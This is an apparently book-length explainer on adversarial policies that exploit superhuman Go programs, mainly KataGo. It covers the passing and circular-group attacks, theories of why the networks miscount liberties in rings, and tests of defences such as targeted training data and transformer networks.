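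The objection is convincing as a point about winning games, and Lan and colleagues accept that they had no systematic way to steer a program into these positions. The objection is weaker as a defence of what the network understands. The white group is just as easy to kill whatever the last move was, and a player who understood this would not forget it after a pointless exchange elsewhere. Looking near the last move is a good habit in normal games, because strong players' moves often need a response. Like the non-robust features in photographs, the location of the last move predicts the right answer well until somebody deliberately breaks the correlation.

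### Telling a sound strategy from an adversarial input

Four questions help separate a good idea from an input that merely confuses a network. Can legal play reach it? Does it work against other opponents? Can a person see why it works? Does it still work under deeper search? The table applies these questions to a joseki rediscovered through self-play, an altered photograph, and Lan and colleagues' added stones.

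| | Rediscovered joseki | Altered photograph | Added stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal play | Reaches it easily | No equivalent, since someone edits the image | Reaches it only if the program wastes a turn |
| Other opponents | Works between human professionals | Often fools other networks, rarely people | Not tested with the same position on other programs |
| Human explanation | Usually available | Mostly missing | Partial: the network relies too much on the last move |
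| Deeper search | Some joseki survive, others don't | No search to deepen | Usually corrects the mistake |

The joseki does best, but even many years of human approval don't guarantee that a sequence is sound. Go professionals quickly abandoned their most common corner patterns once they could check them with superhuman programs.

A photograph altered by a standard attack to fool one network often fools another, because both have learned the same fragile patterns. A Go trick that beats both KataGo and Leela Zero could likewise depend on a weakness they share, so its success against both can mislead. People or a conventional program would make a better test, because neither learned Go the way these networks did. But even people aren't completely independent judges of images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes altered pictures that fooled people who saw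 them only briefly.

Failure in play is stronger evidence against a strategy than people's inability to explain it. Grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's plans unnatural and then learned to find similar ones. People may also see that a move is wrong, as the amateurs did, without knowing what in the network produced it.

Deeper search is the most direct test for mistakes in a game, and it exposes the ones that added stones cause. Lan and colleagues counted only positions that their examiner judged correctly with 800 visits and a hint, so a stronger search had already identified every mistake they report. But a search inherits its value network's errors, so a better check is to play the line to the end against a different program and let the rules determine the winner.

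Adding stones to the board isn't a practical way to beat KataGo, because players can make only legal moves. But a strategy that uses only legal moves isn't necessarily sound, since an opponent trained to beat one fixed network also plays legally.

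## Opponents trained to beat one fixed network

An adversarial policy is a player that researchers train to beat one particular opponent, the victim, by legal moves. It doesn't have to play well against anyone else. The researchers freeze the victim so that it can't learn from its losses, which turns a two-player game into a problem for a single learner:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), where v ~ π_v(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the adversary's action, and v is the victim's action under its fixed strategy, π_v. T is the rule that determines what happens next from both players' actions. Only T′ matters to the adversary, because the victim's behaviour is now as fixed as the rules. The adversary can then be trained with any standard method to find the actions that win most often.

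### From simulated robots to Go

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against fixed networks that controlled simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and the adversarial blocker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. The adversary never learned to stand up. It dropped to the floor in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

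To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by always feeding it the same normal position for the blocker's body. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. Against an ordinary blocker, the blinded runner did worse, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary was winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Odd behavior alone wasn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

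The attack worked less well against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did.

These robots weren't exceptionally good at anything, so their failures might just reflect mediocre training. Timbers and colleagues applied the idea to Go, using a replica of AlphaZero as the victim. Their adversary used tree search, but it took the victim's moves within the search from the victim's own policy. To test how close such an adversary comes to the best possible one, they tried the method on two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where the exact answer is known. With neural networks, it found between 86% and 97% of the victims' true exploitability.

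Wang and colleagues report that in a later version of that work, the adversary beat the AlphaZero replica in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits per move. Nobody outside DeepMind could test the replica's strength, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from chains of earlier results involving two older Go programs and Lee Sedol. Their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a program clearly stronger than any person.

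### How Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and they expected it to be hard to exploit. They let the adversary run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The adversary's training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but the adversary plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. Its network is much smaller than KataGo's and needs about a fiftieth of the computation for each position.

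The search changes most. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. The adversary's search draws each of the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network. Suppose the adversary is considering a threat that wins unless KataGo finds a single saving move, and KataGo's policy network gives that move a probability of only 2% (the figures are invented). An ordinary search would soon settle on the saving move and value the threat at close to −1. The adversary's search values it at

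0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × (+1) = 0.96

and plays it.

This calculation is right if the victim plays without search. If the victim searches and finds the saving move 60% of the time, the threat is worth 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2, but the adversary still values it at 0.96. The researchers also built a version that runs a full search for each of the victim's simulated replies. This corrects the error, but an adversary with 600 visits could need over two million network evaluations per move against a victim with 4,096 visits. In five positions where the simple version had thrown away a won game, simulating just 100 of the victim's visits was enough to find the right move in three of them.

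The adversary also needs opponents it can sometimes beat. Its network starts with random weights, so it would at first lose every game to KataGo and learn little about winning. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo's network without search. Once it won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version. When it reached the strongest network, they increased that network's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

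A high win rate alone wouldn't show that KataGo has a special weakness, because the adversary might simply have become a better Go player. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted to see the adversary lose to players KataGo would beat. They also tracked how much compute the adversary's training used, to rule out the possibility that it won only by training longer than KataGo had.

### Winning by passing

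The adversary's first successful strategy exploits the end of the game. The adversary takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. As in the Go games of Timbers and colleagues, the computer scoring leaves these dead stones on the board. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules used here, an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead on points.

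KataGo without search lost 1,047 of 1,048 games to this adversary, which took only 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, but KataGo lost on the next move by an average of 86 points.

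Even simple scripts won some games against KataGo's network when it played without search. A script that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the bonus points White gets for moving second. The same script won every game against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. A little search was enough to stop these attacks. The scripts mostly failed once KataGo had four visits per move, and the trained adversary could no longer exploit it at 32 visits.

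Several Go players objected in the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that the adversary had won on a technicality. They argued that KataGo had won these games under every rule set that people use, and that the researchers had scored them under different rules from the ones KataGo was playing by.

One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained on these rules. Its network receives the current rules as part of its input, and the team had switched off the option that makes KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. KataGo's training rules do remove some dead stones automatically, but only when the group around them would survive even if its owner passed every turn, which wasn't true in the disputed games. One critic checked this and withdrew the objection. Another accepted the facts but still saw no real problem, because the policy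 network is meant to suggest moves to the search, and even a small search finds that passing loses.

The reply about the rules convincingly shows that KataGo made a real mistake. But people rarely use KataGo without search, so the passing attack provides little evidence about superhuman play.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues blocked the passing attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The old adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new adversary from random weights against this modified KataGo, and it learned a strategy that does not depend on scoring. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected group that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it.

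| KataGo's visits per move | May KataGo pass freely? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | No | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Yes | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Yes | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. It did at least as well against normal KataGo as against the modified version, so it wasn't exploiting the ban on passing. KataGo also had plenty of thinking time. At 4,096 visits it is far stronger than any person, and at ten million a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The result at ten million visits is the least precise because it comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also had to run 1,024 parallel search threads to finish these games in a reasonable time, which usually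 makes a program somewhat weaker for the same number of visits.

Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, though less than 2% as many games. Most of that computation went to KataGo's long searches near the end of the curriculum. A version trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

An expert on the team studied games from different stages of the adversary's training and found no consistent plan in the early ones. Later, the adversary gave up most of the board to draw KataGo into forming one huge group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo would then fill one of its own last two liberties and lose everything. This worked against the network without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary moved on to rings next, but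 they began to beat KataGo with search only when it learned to make the decisive move earlier, several moves before the capture, where search is less likely to find it.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022, after which this adversary mostly stopped winning. Researchers have since beaten the improved versions with retrained adversaries.

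### One game from start to finish

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website where Wang and colleagues published their games, includes an expert's commentary on a typical win by the adversary. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the ban on passing. The adversary plays White and makes poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human would also be happy to take Black's position.

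At move 20, the adversary begins to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board that are dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The commentary suggests that this helps later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

From move 74, the adversary, playing White, starts to use its "dead" stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones link up into a ring around them in the top left, while White's other stones gradually close in from outside. KataGo can still save the ring easily, and would then win by a huge margin. Someone who had been playing Go for a few months might find one of the saving moves.

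KataGo plays elsewhere. At move 189, White closes the last way out, and no defence can save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

In most games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth. In another published game, with 4,096 visits and a ko fight in progress, KataGo's estimates were:

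| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. The adversary's own estimates of who will win change much more gradually in such games.

In all ten of the adversary's losses that the expert examined, it had set up a ring, or nearly one. In four of them it could have captured the ring, either at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo rescue it. In some of these games, the adversary did not treat the capture as urgent because of the error in its search, which modeled KataGo as a player without search who would probably not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but with moves that it might have played anyway to tidy up a winning position. The adversary has no other way to win when the trap fails, and in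 four published losses it finished between 127.5 and 282.5 points behind.

### Using the strategy against other programs

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Both programs are superhuman at these settings. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so its predictions must often have been wrong.

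Ordinary play can't explain even these low win rates. In the comments on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a member of the team calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top human player would be among the best 250 players in the world, and the adversary plays far below that level.

Wu, the creator of KataGo, gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The weakness therefore seems to be common to these programs. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo seem to arise because its way of setting up the ring depends on how KataGo in particular tends to play.

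People adapted the strategy better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, lists the results:

- Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest one available on the Go server KGS. In the other game Pelrine captured the ring, but the program was far enough ahead to win anyway.
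- Pelrine beat the same program after giving it nine handicap stones. With a start like that, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.
- Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. The KataGo network was a newer one than the adversary had trained against.

Other people have since used the same idea to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. So the adversary had found a plan that a person could understand and carry out in new positions against programs the adversary had never played, not just a memorised sequence of moves that happens to beat one set of weights. The player places a small group where the program will surround it, surrounds the program's stones in turn, and captures them before the program defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win.

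### Why it isn't good Go

The adversaries play poorly against opponents who don't share the victim's weaknesses, so their strategies aren't strong in general. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the circular-group adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the circular-group adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

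The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict people's replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some earlier versions of KataGo. This is plausible because it gives away most of the board to set up a single capture, which an opponent who notices the threat can usually prevent with one move.

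The adversary does better on the other three questions for telling a sound strategy from an input that merely confuses a network. It reaches its positions by legal play, without anyone adding stones or forcing KataGo to waste a turn. People understand the strategy well enough to use it themselves. But their explanation of why KataGo loses wouldn't apply to an opponent who could see that the ring was in danger. A human explanation is therefore evidence that a strategy is sound only if it would still hold against a competent player.

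Deeper search gives a mixed answer. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games from an earlier, weaker adversary and went back to KataGo's last chance to win each one. In the original games it had used 1,600 visits. With more, it chose a winning move in:

- two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits
- five at 50,000 and at 100,000
- seven at 250,000
- eight at 500,000

The final adversary had trained against much deeper searches. In five positions from games where the adversary had beaten KataGo searching with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion. Far less search was enough to stop most of Lan and colleagues' attacks, which added stones to the board. Judged only by deeper search, the circular attack would look sounder than it is, because the search inherits the value network's errors.

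### Why it isn't an imperceptible change

The circular attack also differs from the altered photographs that fool image classifiers in that nothing about it is hidden. It takes a couple of hundred moves, and a person watching the game can see the ring closing.

The more important difference is that an attack on an image makes the classifier respond to a change that shouldn't matter, while KataGo fails to respond to a real threat, the imminent capture of the ring. The adversarial blocker in the robot game is more like the image attack, because the runner would have won by ignoring it, and did win once the researchers hid it. KataGo would lose in exactly the same way if it ignored the adversary's stones.

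### Is KataGo still superhuman?

In ordinary games, KataGo is clearly superhuman. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 512 visits per move it rates more than 600 Elo points above the top human player, enough to win about 97% of games. Yet an amateur who knew the trick won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the second fact as decisive. Some readers objected that Pelrine hadn't really beaten KataGo, because a computer had found the strategy using a lot of computation and he had merely carried it out. The author replied that someone who uses a computer to find a refutation of one of former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen's openings, and wins with it, has still beaten Carlsen, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever that knowledge came from.

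A critic responded that ordinary preparation isn't comparable to the access the adversary had. If someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it, it would be unclear who had won. The critic also argued that Carlsen would study a surprise after losing to it once or twice and stop losing, while KataGo's network stays frozen and loses to the same plan 14 times. On this view, part of what looks like poor understanding is an inability to learn between games.

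Preparation against a fixed opponent may help explain the number of losses, but it doesn't explain the mistake itself. No amount of preparation would get Carlsen to overlook a threat that a beginner could see. Pelrine's handicap game also shows that the result had little to do with ordinary playing strength. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo program a nine-stone head start and won, while Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by normal good play in 2026.

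The people closest to the work have changed how they use the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who helped lead both the robot and the Go research, says that the team now writes "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Wu's wording is more precise because it separates how well a program does against its usual opponents from how badly it can do against one that has studied it, a distinction that a single rating can't express.

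## Why Go networks misjudge circular groups

KataGo loses its circular groups because it rates them as safe when they are about to be captured. It judges ordinary groups extremely well, so it must have learned a method close to the correct one for telling which groups are in danger. The positions where it fails are the best available clue to how its method differs from the correct one.

### Liberties counted along the group

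David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in 2023 in the comments on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, is mainly convolutional, so it passes information mostly between neighbouring points, one layer at a time.

A network like this could count a group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. Suppose a stone has an empty point to its north and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, for the liberties further east. The stone can then pass a count of four to its western neighbour. Counts also travel the other way, and each stone adds up what arrives from every side. If the group branches but never loops back on itself, each count travels outward until it reaches the end of a branch, and the total is correct.

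A ring has no end, so information about liberties keeps circulating through its stones, and the network adds the same liberties repeatedly. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes an earlier version of the idea, in which Wu describes the network as in effect walking along the group in every direction until it runs out of stones. In a large ring it never runs out, so it counts the liberties two, three or four times and rates a group in serious danger as very strong.

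To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of what it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity and is harder to learn. Learning this would also rarely improve its results in training. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 natural games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually news among Go players. Even when such a ring occurs, counting without keeping track is often right by luck, because many rings really do have enough liberties. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason for the failure, even if some details were wrong.

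### A chain and a ring

The following example is only an illustration of Wu's hypothesis. The numbers don't come from KataGo.

One group of 16 black stones forms a straight line, and another group of 16 forms a closed square with five stones along each side. The stones are numbered in order along the line and around the square. In both groups, stones 3, 7, 11 and 15 each touch one empty point, a different one for each stone, and the other stones touch none. Each group therefore has four liberties.

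In every round, each stone i sends its neighbour j the message

m(i→j) = L(i) + the message that i received from its other neighbour in the round before

where L(i) is the number of empty points next to stone i. A stone's count is its own L plus the latest messages from both neighbours. This is what stone 3 counts:

| Rounds | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 |
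| 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 32 | 4 | 17 |

In the line, stone 3's count reaches four when information from stone 15 arrives, and then stays there. In the ring, stone 11 is opposite stone 3, so by round 8 information about its liberty has arrived from both directions. That liberty is counted twice, which already makes the total too high. By round 16, information about stone 3's own liberty has also returned from both directions.

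Suppose the ring is in a race with a white group that has six liberties, where whoever fills the other's liberties first wins. Black's ring has four, so Black is losing. A network that counts nine would rate Black as far enough ahead to play elsewhere, as KataGo does in the games it loses.

A real network probably tracks something fuzzier than a literal count of liberties. Wu points out that strong players care about how many moves it would take to capture a group. If a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a connecting move before it can safely fill one of them, the capture takes three moves. A network trained to win would learn this practical count, with all its exceptions, rather than the number of liberties.

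### Doubts about the hypothesis

One reader of *Go has been un-solved* doubted that miscounting fully explained the misjudgment, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. The reader had no better theory, and Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supported the hypothesis, because if it handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, the ring must be causing the failure.

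Wu had also edited positions in which the adversary fooled KataGo. The edits broke the ring at one place but kept the stones inside it surrounded. They consistently eliminated KataGo's misjudgement, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

These edits are good evidence that the closed loop causes the mistake, because they changed little else. They are weaker evidence that the network is counting liberties, since any method that judges safety by working its way along a group could fail on the same positions and recover after the same edits.

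Wu thinks that networks also overcount eyes, and has advised researchers to study eyes first. A network that counted one eye twice would rate the group as completely safe. The effect of overcounting liberties is harder to predict, because a group with many liberties can still die if its neighbours are stronger.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives another example of a rule that fails on rings. Players learn that an eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring connects two eyes that look false by this rule, but both are real and the group lives. People also get this wrong at first. Wu says in the interview that nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge rings, which is more cautious than the comments from 2023.

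Earlier evidence also suggested that Go networks don't learn an exact count. Users of Leela Zero had found positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was in atari. Wu takes this to mean that such networks learn layers of rules of thumb that almost always work but have too many rare exceptions for training to correct them all.

### One stone's difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake inside KataGo's network by comparing its activations, layer by layer, on two positions that differ by a single stone. In one position a group forms a closed ring, and in the other the ring is broken.

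The activations for the two positions were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 large differences appeared in just a few channels. A channel is a set of activations, one for each point on the board, all calculated in the same way. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

The researchers then kept the ring intact and compared the KataGo network they had attacked with a later one that had trained on ring positions. The activations again differed mostly in those few channels of layer 26, and in a similar way, so training against the attack had apparently affected these channels in roughly the same way as breaking the ring.

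This is the closest anyone has come to locating the weakness, but it doesn't show what the channels represent. They could hold a count of liberties, a count of eyes, or a judgment that the group is safe. Under Wu's hypothesis, we would most naturally expect an overcount that builds up over many layers, as in the table above, but the difference appears rather suddenly. That fits better with a step in which the network turns an inflated count into a judgment that the group is safe, though small differences in earlier layers could be hard to see.

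The comparison also does not show that these channels cause KataGo's bad moves. Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela Chess Zero, could test this by setting these channels to their values from the broken ring and checking whether KataGo then moves to save the group.

### Three defences as tests of the cause

Soon after the attack became public, players on the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* discussed whether KataGo could be fixed. Its weakness might resemble those of image classifiers, which can be trained against known attacks but remain open to slightly different ones. But one poster noted that every attack so far belonged to a clear category, such as passing too early or circular groups. The network might therefore learn these categories one at a time until no obvious weaknesses remained. It wouldn't have to be right everywhere, because search could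 correct the smaller errors.

Tseng and colleagues tested this in work released in 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They wanted a Go program that doesn't make losing blunders a person would avoid, and that nobody can learn to beat with little effort. They examined three defences, each of which also gives evidence about a possible cause of the weakness. Adding rings to the training data should help if they are too rare there, training against attackers should help if self-play offers too little variety, and a different kind of network should be immune if convolution is the cause.

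The table includes the first retrained attack, by Wang and colleagues. The visits are those of the program under attack.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on example rings | Original adversary, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same | Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on more rings | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
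| KataGo of May 2024, with further examples | New attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |
| Same | Original adversary, not retrained | 512 | 2.5% |

#### Training on example positions

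Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started some of its self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

Within two months, Wu saw the network's evaluations of many of these positions change dramatically. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. So a convolutional network can learn to recognize rings, and their rarity was at least part of the problem.

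But the network had mostly learned about the particular rings it had trained on. Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary, and it began to win again by capturing rings in a slightly different way. Each gain in win rate took more computation than in the original attack, so the defence had made KataGo harder to beat. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two newer attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a longer and larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

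A person who understands one of these attacks can defend against the others with little extra effort, but for KataGo they seem to be almost separate problems. Wu lists some ways rings can differ: their size, whether they contain a large eye, a small one or none, whether the stones inside are alive or dead, how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved. To illustrate with invented figures, eight such features with three possibilities each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 kinds of ring. An adversary has to find only one kind that it can set up regularly and that KataGo misjudges.

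#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and training the adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

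KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on. After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, despite using only 26% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary from an early version that hadn't yet learned to attack rings. It never played the KataGo versions from the earlier rounds, but it also learned to capture rings. It used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

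The results of these rounds also count against a theory that one commenter had suggested about the first attack. On this theory, a convolutional network can't recognise rings in general, so it learns to avoid them in one corner of the board. When the attacker moves to another corner, the network learns to avoid rings there and forgets the first corner, and the cycle repeats. But with at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, and the adversaries usually beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. KataGo hadn't forgotten the old attacks, which were still in its training data, but what it had learned didn't extend to the next one.

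Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against itself leaves a program stuck with a way of judging groups that fails on rings. The nine rounds gave KataGo different opponents, but each adversary kept repeating one kind of ring, so KataGo saw only a few kinds of attack across many games. This makes it hard to tell from the nine rounds whether variety helps, and more of it might still work. Adding variety with this method would take a lot of computation, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, training with a whole population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while people try to exploit it.

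#### A network without convolution

All the programs known to have the weakness probably used convolutional networks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, where several of the team worked, explains that such networks process information locally and so might struggle with patterns as large as these rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can carry information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. The program learned only from self-play, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from games by convolutional programs.

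The transformer won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Yet at twice that many visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, occasionally beat the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

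The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution. This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that relies on convolution, though Wu had said before the test that a transformer might or might not do better. The rest of the explanation still applies, because a transformer can also learn to add up liberties along a group, and training will do little to push it toward a harder method if that one works in more than 99.9% of games. KataGo's own network wasn't purely local either. Wu had added a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within one layer, but this summary doesn't show which stones are connected to which. The mechanism made KataGo much stronger but didn't protect it from the attack.

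Network design may still affect how severe the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, partly because AlphaZero's design handles both rings and ladders badly. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of this kind was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better than theirs.

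With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they leave open that the problem lies in deep learning more generally. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because rings are rare in professional games, so a network trained only on human games might misjudge them just as badly. Self-play adds to the problem because neither side has an incentive to build a trap it can't recognize. The main difference between KataGo and a person seems to be how many examples each needs. Wu says that people can often grasp the idea after a few, while a network has to train on enough of the possible variations to become mostly right.

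### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that has nothing to do with rings. They started training from the same early adversary, to encourage it to explore, and set it against the KataGo network of December 2023. It learned to win 91% of its games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a typical game looks normal for more than 100 moves, with KataGo taking an early lead. Then KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason:

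1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own stones, in a place where the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone at once. But this would restore exactly the board that existed before step 1, and a rule called positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board.
4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life.

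KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. Without the rule, the gift would also be pointless, because KataGo would gain nothing from the exchange.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that they hardly depended on which version of the superko rule applied. In well over 99.9% of positions the version makes no difference. The same arrangement of stones also comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves happen in a different order and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned that the shape is harmless and doesn't account for the one order of moves that makes it harmful.

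If that is right, the network makes similar mistakes with the gift and the ring. It relies on a rule that almost always works, and the adversary steers the game to an exception. Search corrects the mistake with the gift more easily. The gift goes wrong within two or three moves, so a deeper search usually finds the problem, and the attack becomes much weaker as KataGo's visits increase. A ring may be in danger long before the capture, and the value network misjudges most of the positions in between.

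### KataGo's weakness in 2026

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem remains unsolved. There are too many combinations of features to cover by hand, and some will still make the network fail.

KataGo could judge most ring positions correctly and still be vulnerable to an adversary. If it judged 99% of them correctly, someone who picked a position at random would rarely see a mistake, but an adversary could use all its training to search for the other 1%. For the same reason, KataGo's good results on known positions are weak evidence of how it would do against a new attack.

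The program has changed considerably since the last published attack. The KataGo project announced a very strong new network on its training site in April 2026. Release notes from April 2025 to May 2026, most recently KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe new kinds of training data, bug fixes and experimental support for training transformers. One of these releases added an optional memory for people who use KataGo to analyse games, which doesn't change the network. If KataGo finds a move it had overlooked deep in a line of play, it can use that finding when the user returns to an earlier position, which might help someone study a ring.

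Later in 2026, KataGo released a full transformer network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the online analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the network gives significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. Better reading of fights could well help it judge some circular groups.

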